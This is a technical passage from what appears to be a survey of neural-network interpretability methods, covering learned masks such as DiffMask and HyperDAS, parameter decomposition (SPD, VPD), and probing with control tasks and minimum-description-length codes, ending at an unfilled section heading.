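De Cao and colleagues use a small digit-counting network to illustrate the problem they wanted to avoid. Given two digits to compare, say 8 and 1, and a sequence such as 8 1 8 3 8 1, the network decides whether the sequence has more 8s than 1s. Here the answer is yes, by three to two. Exact erasure, which searches for the smallest part of the input that preserves the answer, keeps a single 8, because one 8 is more than no 1s. But the network could not be right over 99% of the time if it relied on one digit, so it must have counted both the 8s and the 1s.

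This error is hindsight bias. The search starts from the answer and looks for the smallest input that reproduces it, whereas the network had to compute the answer from the whole sequence.

DiffMask gives a different result at each depth. When the classifiers can read only the embeddings, they keep every digit, because nothing at that stage shows which digits the question is about. When they can also read the next layer, they keep all the 8s and 1s and drop the 3.

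To measure the error, De Cao and colleagues needed a case where they knew the right explanation. They limited the output of the network's first layer to two numbers per digit so that they could plot it. Digits in the question formed one group and all other digits another, so this layer evidently filters the sequence, and the recurrent layer after it must do the counting. A correct explanation should therefore give equal weight to the hidden states of all the 8s and 1s and none to the rest. They compared each method's weights with the correct ones using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most about 0.69. Exact erasure and integrated gradients, a popular gradient method, both scored 0.27. Two methods that add noise instead of deleting scored 0.18 and 0.24, and DiffMask scored 0.00.

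This success probably depends on DiffMask's classifiers being too weak to count. They are shallow, and in this test they read states from before the counting. A predictor that could count could work out that the answer is yes, keep one 8, and meet the objective with fewer digits. De Cao and colleagues criticise an earlier method because its predictor reads later layers, which may already contain the answer. Phillips and colleagues' image predictor has the same problem, because it reads the 256 numbers from which the image classifier makes its final decision.

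Sharing one predictor across all inputs saves computation and also changes the masks. When De Cao and colleagues fitted the masks to each input separately, the results resembled those of erasure. A shared predictor has to learn rules that work across the dataset, so it is less able to fit the quirks of a single example.

DiffMask was also applied to BERT. In one example, the question is where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage mentions both Stanford University, where they practised, and the Santa Clara Marriott, where they stayed. Exact erasure keeps little besides the answer and drops even the question. DiffMask keeps the question, the word "practice" and the names that could be answers. It drops the hotel only when its classifiers have access to layers as deep as 13 to 16 of the model's 24. When BERT answered questions incorrectly, DiffMask still kept the words of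 the right answer about 60% of the time, which may mean that the right answer was still a candidate.

On a sentiment task, DiffMask removed 46.3% of the input tokens without lowering the model's score. The model worked without the separator markers in the input, but not without the hidden states at their positions, where it seems to collect information about the sentence. Masking only the words would not have revealed this difference.

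### Predicting where a concept is held

Activation patching has a similar search problem, because the researcher has to decide which token to patch. Suppose a model completes "Vienna is in" with "Austria". Patching in an activation from the text "I love Paris" should change this to "France", if the researcher picks the right tokens. Patching the whole vector would also transfer everything else the model represents about Paris, such as its language. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns a small set of directions for one concept and replaces only the part of the vector that lies along them:

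h_new = h + Rᵀ(Rh′ − Rh)

Here *h* is the vector from the Vienna text, *h′* is the vector from the Paris text, and the rows of *R* are the directions. DAS learns *R* by gradient descent, but someone still has to choose the tokens, and usually picks the last token of the name.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a transformer to predict both the tokens and the directions. It reads a description such as "the country of a city" along with the language model's hidden states on both texts. It then scores every pair of tokens, one from each text, and can also choose to leave a token alone. Finally it outputs a vector *v* that adapts a shared set of directions *R′* to the concept:

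R = R′(I − 2vvᵀ / vᵀv)

The expression in brackets is a reflection, which keeps the directions at right angles to each other. HyperDAS is closer than DiffMask to a hypernetwork in the strict sense because it outputs numbers that define a computation, but these numbers are not the language model's weights.

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS with Llama 3 8B on RAVEL, a benchmark that averages how often the patch changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves other attributes alone. HyperDAS scored 84.7, compared with 76.0 for the best previous method, a version of DAS that always patches the last token of the name. Training HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation as training the earlier method.

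Sun and colleagues warn that a supervised method with too much power can produce false positives by inserting new information into the model instead of finding what is there. They found two ways for HyperDAS to score well without locating the concept. One relies on the benchmark's rule that the answer should change only if the text asks about the attribute being patched. HyperDAS could check whether the text asks about that attribute and intervene only if it does. They prevented this by not showing the predictor the part of the text that asks about an attribute.

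The other arises because token choices can be fractional during training. A penalty is meant to push HyperDAS towards pairing each token with at most one other. When the penalty was too strong, HyperDAS blended the vectors of many tokens and still scored about 94% on one type of entity. It failed completely when Sun and colleagues forced it to choose whole tokens.

Even the working version selects some odd positions. For city names that are three tokens long, it usually reads the attribute from the last token of one name but writes it to the second-to-last token of the other. In deep layers, it often writes to punctuation in texts formatted as code. Sun and colleagues note that such tokens were not previously known to store attributes. But a successful patch shows only that a new value takes effect at that position, and the model may normally store the old value elsewhere.

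If the model stores a concept in one place, reading and writing should use the same token. A version trained to treat the two texts symmetrically averaged 76.9, barely above the older method. On cities alone it scored slightly higher than the unrestricted version, about 84 to 82, but it fell furthest behind on verbs. Requiring a single location therefore does little to lower the score for some concepts but lowers it a great deal for others.

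### Splitting the weights into pieces

All these methods mask units that the researcher chose in advance, such as words or tokens. Parameter decomposition learns the units as well. In Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, the method (SPD for short) writes each weight matrix of a frozen network as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

Each piece is a rank-one matrix. Given an activation vector *h*, it computes the number Vᵀh, which measures how far *h* points in the direction *V*, and outputs the vector *U* multiplied by that number. The method can split a matrix into more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate computations that share the same neurons.

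A second network, the causal importance function, gives each piece a score *g* between 0 and 1 for each input. The score isn't the mask itself but the lowest value the mask can take:

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with a score of 1 always runs at full strength. A piece with a score of 0 can have any strength, including full strength. Training penalises high scores and also penalises any difference between the masked network's output and the original. A piece should therefore get a low score only if its strength doesn't matter, whatever the strength of the other low-scoring pieces.

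An ordinary mask sets a weaker condition because it tests only the case where all the unwanted parts are off together. Suppose one part adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so an ordinary mask would drop them. Random ablation will often weaken one more than the other, which changes the output, so both need high scores.

In the digit task, the same condition would rule out keeping only one 8, because restoring both 1s and neither of the other 8s would change the answer. The mask would have to keep all three 8s. It could still remove the 1s, since removing them can't turn a yes into a no. Random ablation would therefore reduce hindsight bias in this example but not eliminate it.

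The SPD experiments used toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. One network compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. SPD found five pieces, one for each input, which matched the true weights almost exactly in direction and size. In another network, where 50 neurons compute 100 functions, it found one piece of the input matrix for each function. When the penalty was too low, several pieces shared a function, and when it was too high, the scores of necessary pieces fell well below 1 and the output became less accurate.

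### Adversarial ablation in a language model

Random ablation proved too weak for language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that after training with random ablation, an optimiser could still choose values of *r* that made the output worse than random guessing. The paper's method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore uses an optimiser at each training step to search for the values of *r* that most damage the output, and trains the pieces and scores against them. VPD also penalises pieces that are important very often, to split up those that do two unrelated jobs.

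Requiring complete robustness would be too strict. If half of 100 unused pieces add 0.01 to the output and the other half subtract 0.01, they normally cancel, but an optimiser that keeps only the positive ones can shift the output by 0.5. To prevent such tuning to a single text, Bushnaq and colleagues test the decomposition with the same *r* for every text in a batch. They admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

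In a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, VPD split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, 205 pieces had a score above zero at any one position in a text. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different pieces in place. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

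| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Low-scoring pieces at random strength | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

Late training lowers the loss very slowly, so the difference between 2.71 and 2.94 represents a lot of training. With only the pieces marked important, the model performs about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues could easily have improved the score in the last row by including this kind of mask in the training objective. They chose not to, because a better score would not have meant that the pieces captured more of the model's computation.

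Adversarial tests revealed a more serious limit. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful values of *r*, and 25.3 after 160 steps. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore change the output drastically, although part of the divergence may come from the harmless noise described above.

The pieces were often easy to interpret. Some responded to opening brackets, others to forms of "to be". Most pieces in the attention blocks covered several heads. For example, many heads in the second layer attend to recent tokens. Removing a single piece greatly reduced this attention, while removing other pieces had little effect. A mask over whole heads would have split this mechanism up. The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available varied eightfold. In transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders,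 the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the number available. This suggests that VPD's pieces depend more on the model and less on the method's settings.

### Six pieces or a hundred and fifty

Bushnaq and colleagues used the pieces to look for circuits behind particular predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They fitted new importance scores to this one prediction, without the predictor. When they switched off every piece with a score of 0, as an ordinary mask does, the remaining six gave "her" a probability of 0.895. Four of these carry the princess's gender to the next position, and two respond to the verb and promote a pronoun.

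The same six pieces also produce "her" after "The lady lost". But when an optimiser chose the strengths of the pieces outside this circuit, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that included this adversarial test kept 150 pieces, and even then the probability could fall to 0.443. The smaller circuit leaves out pieces that normally suppress other predictions, because there are none to suppress when everything outside the circuit is switched off.

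Since an adversarial search can also exploit noise, 150 may be too many. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing a few pieces of the second layer's attention output from the intact model reduced the probability to 0.015. Removing the same pieces from a circuit, with the rest of the model switched off, left it at almost 1. The intact model therefore depends on these pieces, which a test on the isolated circuit would not have shown.

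Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much of the work on learned masks, and Drori's circuits for nonsense tasks support this view. Such masks are still useful because they show which parts are sufficient, but a small circuit may be small because the mask removed everything that would have interfered with it.

VPD's account of the model is also incomplete. The arrows in its circuit diagrams don't show how one piece's output is computed from another's, and they come from gradients, which can underestimate an influence. The model is also tiny by current standards, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to require further improvements to the method.

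### Whether the predictor does the work itself

A predictor that can compute the answer itself can choose a mask that produces that answer, and the mask then reflects the predictor's computation rather than the network's. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with L2X, a method that trains the predictor together with the classifier that reads the masked input. On handwritten digits, L2X kept one pixel per image and still classified 96.0% of the images correctly. The value of a single pixel carries too little information for that. The predictor had recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position, which the classifier had learned to decode.

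To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator on images with about half the pixels removed at random. The evaluator learns to predict the digit from any set of pixels, but it never trains on the predictor's choices and so can't learn the code. Its accuracy on the pixels L2X selected was 11.4%, close to guessing. Hooker and colleagues' retraining test would not detect the code, because a network retrained on the masked images could also learn it.

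L2X can also omit a value that determines which other values matter. Jethani and colleagues describe a hospital model in which a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. The predictor can read the blood test, keep the more informative image and drop the test, because the choice of image already reveals the test result. In simulated data with such a value, L2X kept it in only 24 to 62% of cases, while a method whose classifier learned from random masks always kept it.

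Freezing the main network helps with both problems. A frozen network can't learn a code, and if it uses the blood test to select which image to rely on, it still needs the test. But a predictor can also exploit what the frozen network already does. For instance, it could classify a review as negative and keep whichever words most reliably make the network answer "negative", even if other words determined the answer on the full text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) used a similar method to pass the evaluator test. It reports that ten words, chosen for their statistical association with a label, let the evaluator recover that label up to 83.7% of the time on film reviews.

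The predictor's size and inputs therefore matter. SPD's importance function for each piece is a tiny network that reads one number, Vᵀh, and can hardly solve a task by itself. VPD uses an eight-layer transformer. Its published dimensions imply more than 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the language model it explains. It reads activations from every layer, and at each position it can also use later parts of the text, which the language model can't. By De Cao and colleagues' standard, it is free to use hindsight.

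The ablation limits this. The scores can't make a piece stronger than it is in the original model, and other pieces may return at any strength. The chosen pieces must therefore give the right output both alone and in combination with the rest, which leaves much less room for a code. This protection depends on how well the search finds harmful combinations, and VPD's results after 160 steps show that the protection is far from complete.

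Another check is to test a method on networks with random weights. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines methods that match the steps of a proposed algorithm to a network's activations and then test the match by patching. If the matching function can take any form, under mild conditions any algorithm fits any network. In experiments, learned matches were almost perfect even for untrained networks, and they remained accurate on new test data. Good results on new inputs are therefore not enough to show that a flexible method has found something real. HyperDAS uses only linear directions, which removes some of this freedom, but its choice of tokens can still be a complicated function of both texts.

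A researcher can also test a piece without any predictor. Bushnaq and colleagues removed two pieces that promote the closing angle bracket from the intact model, and its probability fell from 0.547 to 0.046. They also edited a piece by hand. They had found one that responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)" but hardly to the same character elsewhere. They replaced its output direction *U* with one that promotes the letter "o":

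U_new = −α · u_o / |u_o|

Here *u_o* is the direction that raises the score of "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because the number this piece reads is negative on emoticons. The edited model tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces, as the researchers intended.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With ten examples, LoRA disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the hand edit, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it did better on both. They call their example cherry-picked because they chose emoticons knowing that the model had a few pieces devoted almost entirely to them.

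## Probes that predict concepts from activations

In probing, researchers start with a concept that people can label, such as plural nouns, and look for activations that predict it, whereas with masks and decompositions they first pick out parts of a network and then work out what those parts represent. As in the example of "keys" and "cabinet", they label words, save the words' activation vectors at one layer of the frozen network and train a classifier to predict the labels from these vectors. They then test the classifier on sentences from outside the training data and repeat the procedure for the other layers, with a new classifier for each.

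The usual classifier for a yes-or-no concept is logistic regression. It calculates the probability that the concept is present as

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

where the *h* values are activations, the *w* values are the probe's weights, *b* is its bias and σ is the sigmoid. Training adjusts the weights and the bias to make the correct labels as probable as possible. For a concept with many labels, such as parts of speech, the probe calculates one weighted sum per label and applies a softmax. Both versions are linear probes, because the activations enter only through weighted sums. Some researchers use small neural networks with one or two hidden layers instead.

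The choice of examples limits what a probe can find. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a probe for politicians. If every example is a person's name, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for anything political. If the negative examples are random words, it can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for people in general.

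A probe's accuracy is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, probed a translation model and a language model, both LSTMs. Their probe identified English parts of speech in the translation model with 93.5% accuracy, only 1.9 percentage points better than giving each word its most common tag (91.6%). In two of their twelve comparisons, the probe did worse than this baseline.

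### Ranking neurons

A linear probe has a weight for every neuron, so Dalvi and colleagues rank neurons by the absolute value of their weights. The ranking depends on the penalty used in training. Theirs is the elastic net, which combines L1 and L2:

loss = −Σ log p(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|wᵢ| + λ₂ Σwᵢ²

The difference between the penalties matters most when neurons are correlated. Suppose three neurons have these invented activations on four words:

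| Word | Plural? | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keys | yes | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| key | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key | no | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Neurons 1 and 2 are identical, rising by 1 for a plural and by 2 for a capital letter, while neuron 3 responds only to capitals. No threshold on neuron 1 separates plurals from singulars, because "Key" has a higher value than "keys". Subtracting neuron 3 from neuron 1 removes the effect of the capital, so a threshold on the difference can separate them. For example, a probe could give neurons 1 and 2 weights that sum to 4, give neuron 3 a weight of −4, and use a bias of −2. It would then assign each plural word a 0.88 probability of being plural and each singular word 0.12.

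The probe can divide the combined weight of 4 between the two copies in any proportion without changing its predictions. As with masks, L1 leaves the division arbitrary, while L2 makes it equal, because the L2 penalty is 16 for weights of 4 and 0 but only 8 for weights of 2 and 2. Real neurons are rarely exact copies, and when two are nearly identical, L1 tends to keep the slightly more useful one and drop the other. With the elastic net, the L2 term shares the weight between the copies, and the L1 term pushes the weights of irrelevant neurons to zero.

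Ranking neurons by weight can therefore mislead under either penalty. Under L1, a neuron with zero weight may carry the same information as the top-ranked neuron. Under L2, ten copies of an informative neuron would each get a tenth of the weight and might all rank below a less informative neuron without copies.

Other rankings need no classifier. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, rank neurons by the difference of means between words with the concept and words without it. With more than two labels, they add up the differences between all pairs of labels. Another method picks a threshold above which a neuron counts as firing and measures the overlap with the concept:

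overlap = (words where the neuron fires and the concept is present) / (words where at least one of these is true)

The measures disagree about the three neurons:

| Measure | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weight, shared equally (L2 or elastic net) | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Probe weight, one possible result under L1 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Difference of means | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlap, with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

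With the weight shared equally, neuron 3 ranks first, although its value alone gives no information about whether a word is plural. The difference of means is better for finding which neurons respond to plurals. But the difference of means and the overlap both evaluate neurons one at a time, so they miss any neuron that is informative only in combination with others, as Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi point out in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2022).

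Another complication is that if a neuron's activations were ten times as large, a probe could make the same predictions with a tenth of the weight, while the difference of means would be ten times as large. Sajjad and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to normalise each neuron first by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

### Testing a ranking

Dalvi and colleagues tested their ranking by setting all but a tenth of the neurons to zero and running the probe again. For English parts of speech in the translation model, accuracy was 69.8% with the top tenth and 15.8% with the bottom tenth, so the ranking evidently reflects what the probe relies on. However, when they trained new probes on each tenth, accuracy was 89.1% for the top tenth and 80.6% for the bottom tenth. Most of the information was therefore available even from the neurons ranked last.

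Dalvi and colleagues measured how concentrated each concept was by counting the top neurons that together make up a quarter of the probe's weight. Months of the year took only a couple of neurons, whereas nouns and verbs each took several dozen. Of the ten words that most activated one "month" neuron, nine were names of months and the other was "presidential".

The standard test of a neuron ranking is to train a probe on the top-ranked neurons, but Antverg and Belinkov object that this also measures the quality of the probe. To separate the quality of the ranking from that of the probe, they tested three rankings, the reverse of each, and a random ranking. They tried all seven with a linear probe and with one that assumes each neuron's activations follow a normal distribution, for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in a multilingual version of BERT.

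In almost half of the cases, the original rankings did better than random ones and random ones did better than reversed ones, as expected. In the others, one of the probes did better with random or even reversed neurons than the other probe did with its own top-ranked ones. The bell-curve probe often won because it was better at memorising the labels of particular words, which is not evidence that its ranking was better. Random neurons can also do well, as Fan and colleagues found when a linear classifier on 100 random BERT neurons was right about parts of speech 92% of the time.

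Comparing the methods' choices of neurons with the same probe is safer. The linear probe was more accurate with the bell-curve method's neurons than with its own when the sets were small, but less accurate when they were larger. This is probably because the bell-curve method picks neurons greedily, which works well for the first few but becomes less reliable as the set grows.

### Sparse probing of the Pythia models

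Gurnee and colleagues avoided much of this problem by limiting a linear probe to *k* neurons and looking for the best set of that size. Their 2023 study was one of the largest of single neurons in language models at the time. It covered more than 100 features in seven models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and varied *k* from 256 down to 1. They probed only feed-forward neurons, because each passes through its own nonlinear function and is therefore more likely to have its own meaning.

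For most values of *k*, they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer and fewer neurons. For small *k*, they used an algorithm that can find a provably optimal set of neurons. To save time, they first kept only the neurons with the largest differences of means, so the set is provably optimal only among those neurons. This filter would probably have discarded neuron 3 in the example above.

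They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A single neuron was often enough to predict the general context of a text. One neuron responded to French and another to patent documents. A third responded to the word "return" in code written in Go but not in other programming languages. Setting a French neuron to zero increased the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 feed-forward neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000.

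The results were different for compound words such as "social security". Many neurons in the early layers seemed to detect this phrase, since they responded to it but not to either word in other pairs. But on a wider range of text, they also responded to many unrelated phrases. Three of them together were much more reliable. Each responded to different unrelated phrases, so the sum of their activations was high for "social security" and lower for nearly everything else.

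This is an example of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature to a combination of neurons. Superposition works particularly well for word pairs because only one pair can occur at a given position, so the features rarely interfere with each other. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example found in the neurons of a real language model.

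Superposition makes it risky to judge a neuron by the texts that activate it most. When Gurnee and colleagues searched ten billion tokens for the strongest activations of one neuron affected by superposition, 16 of the top 20 came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at these examples would have missed the many other phrases the neuron responds to.

A high F1 score can also be misleading. One neuron scored above 0.95 for detecting the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in ordinary text. The rest were on section headings, which hardly affected the score because they are so rare among random words. In this case, "titles and headings" is itself a sensible concept. Whether a neuron responds to one concept or to several unrelated ones depends partly on which concepts people have thought to label.

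Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, though the number used for parts of speech changed little with size. Some facts about people had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that other features split as models grow. For example, a small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, and a larger one separate neurons for abbreviations and for shouting.

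They concluded that superposition helps models perform well, and predicted that attempts to remove it would either hide it or make models uncompetitive. OpenAI's later weight-sparse transformers fit this prediction fairly well, since they are easier to interpret but need far more computation than ordinary models of the same ability. Much of the research on superposition has instead stopped treating the neuron as the basic unit and turned to methods such as sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition.

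### Skills that no single word reveals

For concepts that belong to a whole text rather than to a word, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the text, which makes a neuron for French nouns hard to distinguish from a neuron for French. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, avoid averaging by adding a "soft prompt" after each question, a sequence of 20 vectors trained to help the frozen model give the right answer. They record the neurons' activations at the positions of these vectors, where the model can gather information from the whole question because the vectors come last.

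They then calculate the correlation between each neuron's activation *a* and some number *m* for each question:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(mᵢ − m̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² )

The number *m* can be a label, such as 1 for questions that require spatial reasoning and 0 for others, or a continuous quantity, such as the model's loss on each question. With a 0/1 label, *r* is the difference of means divided by the neuron's standard deviation, times a constant that is the same for all neurons. The method therefore ranks neurons by difference of means, corrected for scale.

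Zhao and colleagues tested this on a 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5 and found neurons whose activations differed between questions about spatial reasoning and questions about metaphors. This may not show much about skills, since the two kinds of question also use different words. On HANS, a dataset designed to detect models that rely on superficial cues, such as shared words, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the ten best neurons had correlations above 0.43, which is moderate. For comparison, Neuron 1 in the earlier example has a correlation of 0.45 with plurals, even though it responds more to "Key" than to "keys".

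Their most interesting result came from using the loss as *m* on multiple-choice arithmetic, which required no labels. They looked at the ten questions on which one neuron highly correlated with the loss had its lowest activations. All ten were multiplications that one can answer from the last digit. For example, 56510 × 52373 must end in 0, so any option that ends in another digit is wrong. Ordinary probing could have revealed this shortcut only if somebody had already thought of labelling it.

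Searching so many neurons at 20 positions will turn up some high correlations by chance, so neurons found this way need to be checked on new examples. For spatial reasoning, Zhao and colleagues plotted the activations on the same examples they used to select the neuron. They acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational.

### Accuracy that comes from the probe

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk". If a probe can recognise this word from the activations, it can memorise that "walk" is a verb, even if the network represents nothing about verbs in general.

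Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can memorise. They give each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it keeps in every sentence. "Walk" might always be an adjective and "dog" always a preposition. No network could have learned these labels from ordinary text, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

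selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

They tested this on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real labels but over 20 points better on the random ones, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Dropout, the usual way to restrain probes at the time, didn't make the large probe more selective, but shrinking its hidden layer did.

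Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which may explain its small lead in accuracy.

Control tasks are still in use. The score on random labels depends on the activations as well as the probe, so a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), goes a little too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced a trained model with one that had random weights, accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially with all three probing methods it compared. A probe can thus appear more selective because the activations make words harder to recognise.

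### Simple or complex probes

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite, that one should use the most accurate probe available. In their view, the aim of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the labels *T* and the activations *R*, which is how much knowing *R* reduces uncertainty about *T*:

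I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − (average loss of the probe)

*H(T)* is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and *H(T | R)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. No probe can have an average loss below *H(T | R)*, so a probe can underestimate the information but not overestimate it, and the probe with the lowest average loss gives the closest estimate.

Pimentel and colleagues also question whether memorising should count against a probe, since knowing that "walk" can be a verb is part of knowing English. They dispute one of Hewitt and Liang's examples, in which the larger probe often mistook names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for plurals, perhaps because it combined signs of a name with signs of a plural. Hewitt and Liang suggest that flexible probes are less faithful to the network for this reason. Pimentel and colleagues reply that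 a more accurate probe would make fewer mistakes overall.

In their own experiments, they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The best probe reduced it to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, so context removed only an additional 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better on parts of speech in just five of the eleven languages tested. On grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

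In principle, a probe on BERT's vectors can do at least as well as one on fastText's, because BERT's vectors contain enough information to identify the word and look up its fastText vector. The probes evidently couldn't learn to do this from the available examples, so even the most powerful ones measured how easy the information was to use as well as how much of it there was.

A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the labels than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, which is almost certain, the activations contain exactly as much. Measured by mutual information, every layer is then equally good, and a perfect probe would teach researchers about language but nothing about the network. Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion. It seems a better reason to measure something other than the amount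 of information than to prefer complex probes, and they recommend that future work study how easy the information is to extract.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending it takes −log₂ *p* bits. With 45 parts of speech and no probe, each label takes about 5.5 bits. With a probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, it takes 1 bit, and with a probability of 0.99, it takes 0.014 bits.

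Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, so its complexity has to count too. In the "online" version, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on these labels and use it for the next block, train a new one on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels:

total = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in each later block | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

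Here *K* is the number of possible labels and *t₁* is the size of the first block. If a simple rule connects the activations to the labels, the probe learns it early and needs few bits to encode the remaining labels. Random labels need many bits for longer because the probe has to learn each word's label separately. The table shows code lengths for ELMo in thousands of bits, where shorter is better.

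| Layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, real labels | Code length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones. This can happen because layer 0 contains no context and the random labels don't depend on context. But the code for the random labels was much longer, since the probe needed far more examples to learn them. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. At layer 0, eight of them were more accurate on the random labels, but the real labels had the shorter code in all ten.

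A second version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Training starts with a large probe and removes neurons that take more bits to send than they save, so the probe's complexity doesn't have to be chosen in advance. At layer 0, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each shrank to 33 and 49 for the real labels, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones. This makes the dispute over simple and complex probes much less important, since a probe can have any complexity as long as the code length accounts for it.

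Voita and Titov found that the two codes gave similar results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) prefers the online code, citing earlier work in which the variational code often considerably overestimated the length. The online code is also easier to implement because it uses an ordinary probe, but it requires training one for each block.

A short code does not mean that the network learned the concept in training. In another experiment on parts of speech, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced the weights above them with random ones. The online code was 462 thousand bits for the word vectors alone, 294 thousand for the first layer of the random network, and 192 thousand for the first layer of the trained one. Mixing in neighbouring words with random weights therefore accounted for more than half of the trained layer's improvement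 over the word vectors.

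## What a successful probe does and does not show

A probe that beats its baselines on new sentences shows that a concept can be decoded from the activations. Researchers need separate evidence to show that the network uses the concept or that the probe will recognise it wherever it occurs.

Suppose a probe uses the vector at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" to predict whether the subject is singular or plural. Its accuracy on new sentences, compared with a control such as Hewitt and Liang's random labels, is enough to support the claim that this information can be decoded from the vector. To show that the network uses the information, a researcher has to change it from plural to singular inside the network and check whether the model now prefers "is" to "are". To show that the probe will detect plural subjects elsewhere, the researcher has to test it on the kind of text it will be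 used on, which may be longer, come from other sources or be processed by a newer version of the model.

### Removing a concept from the activations

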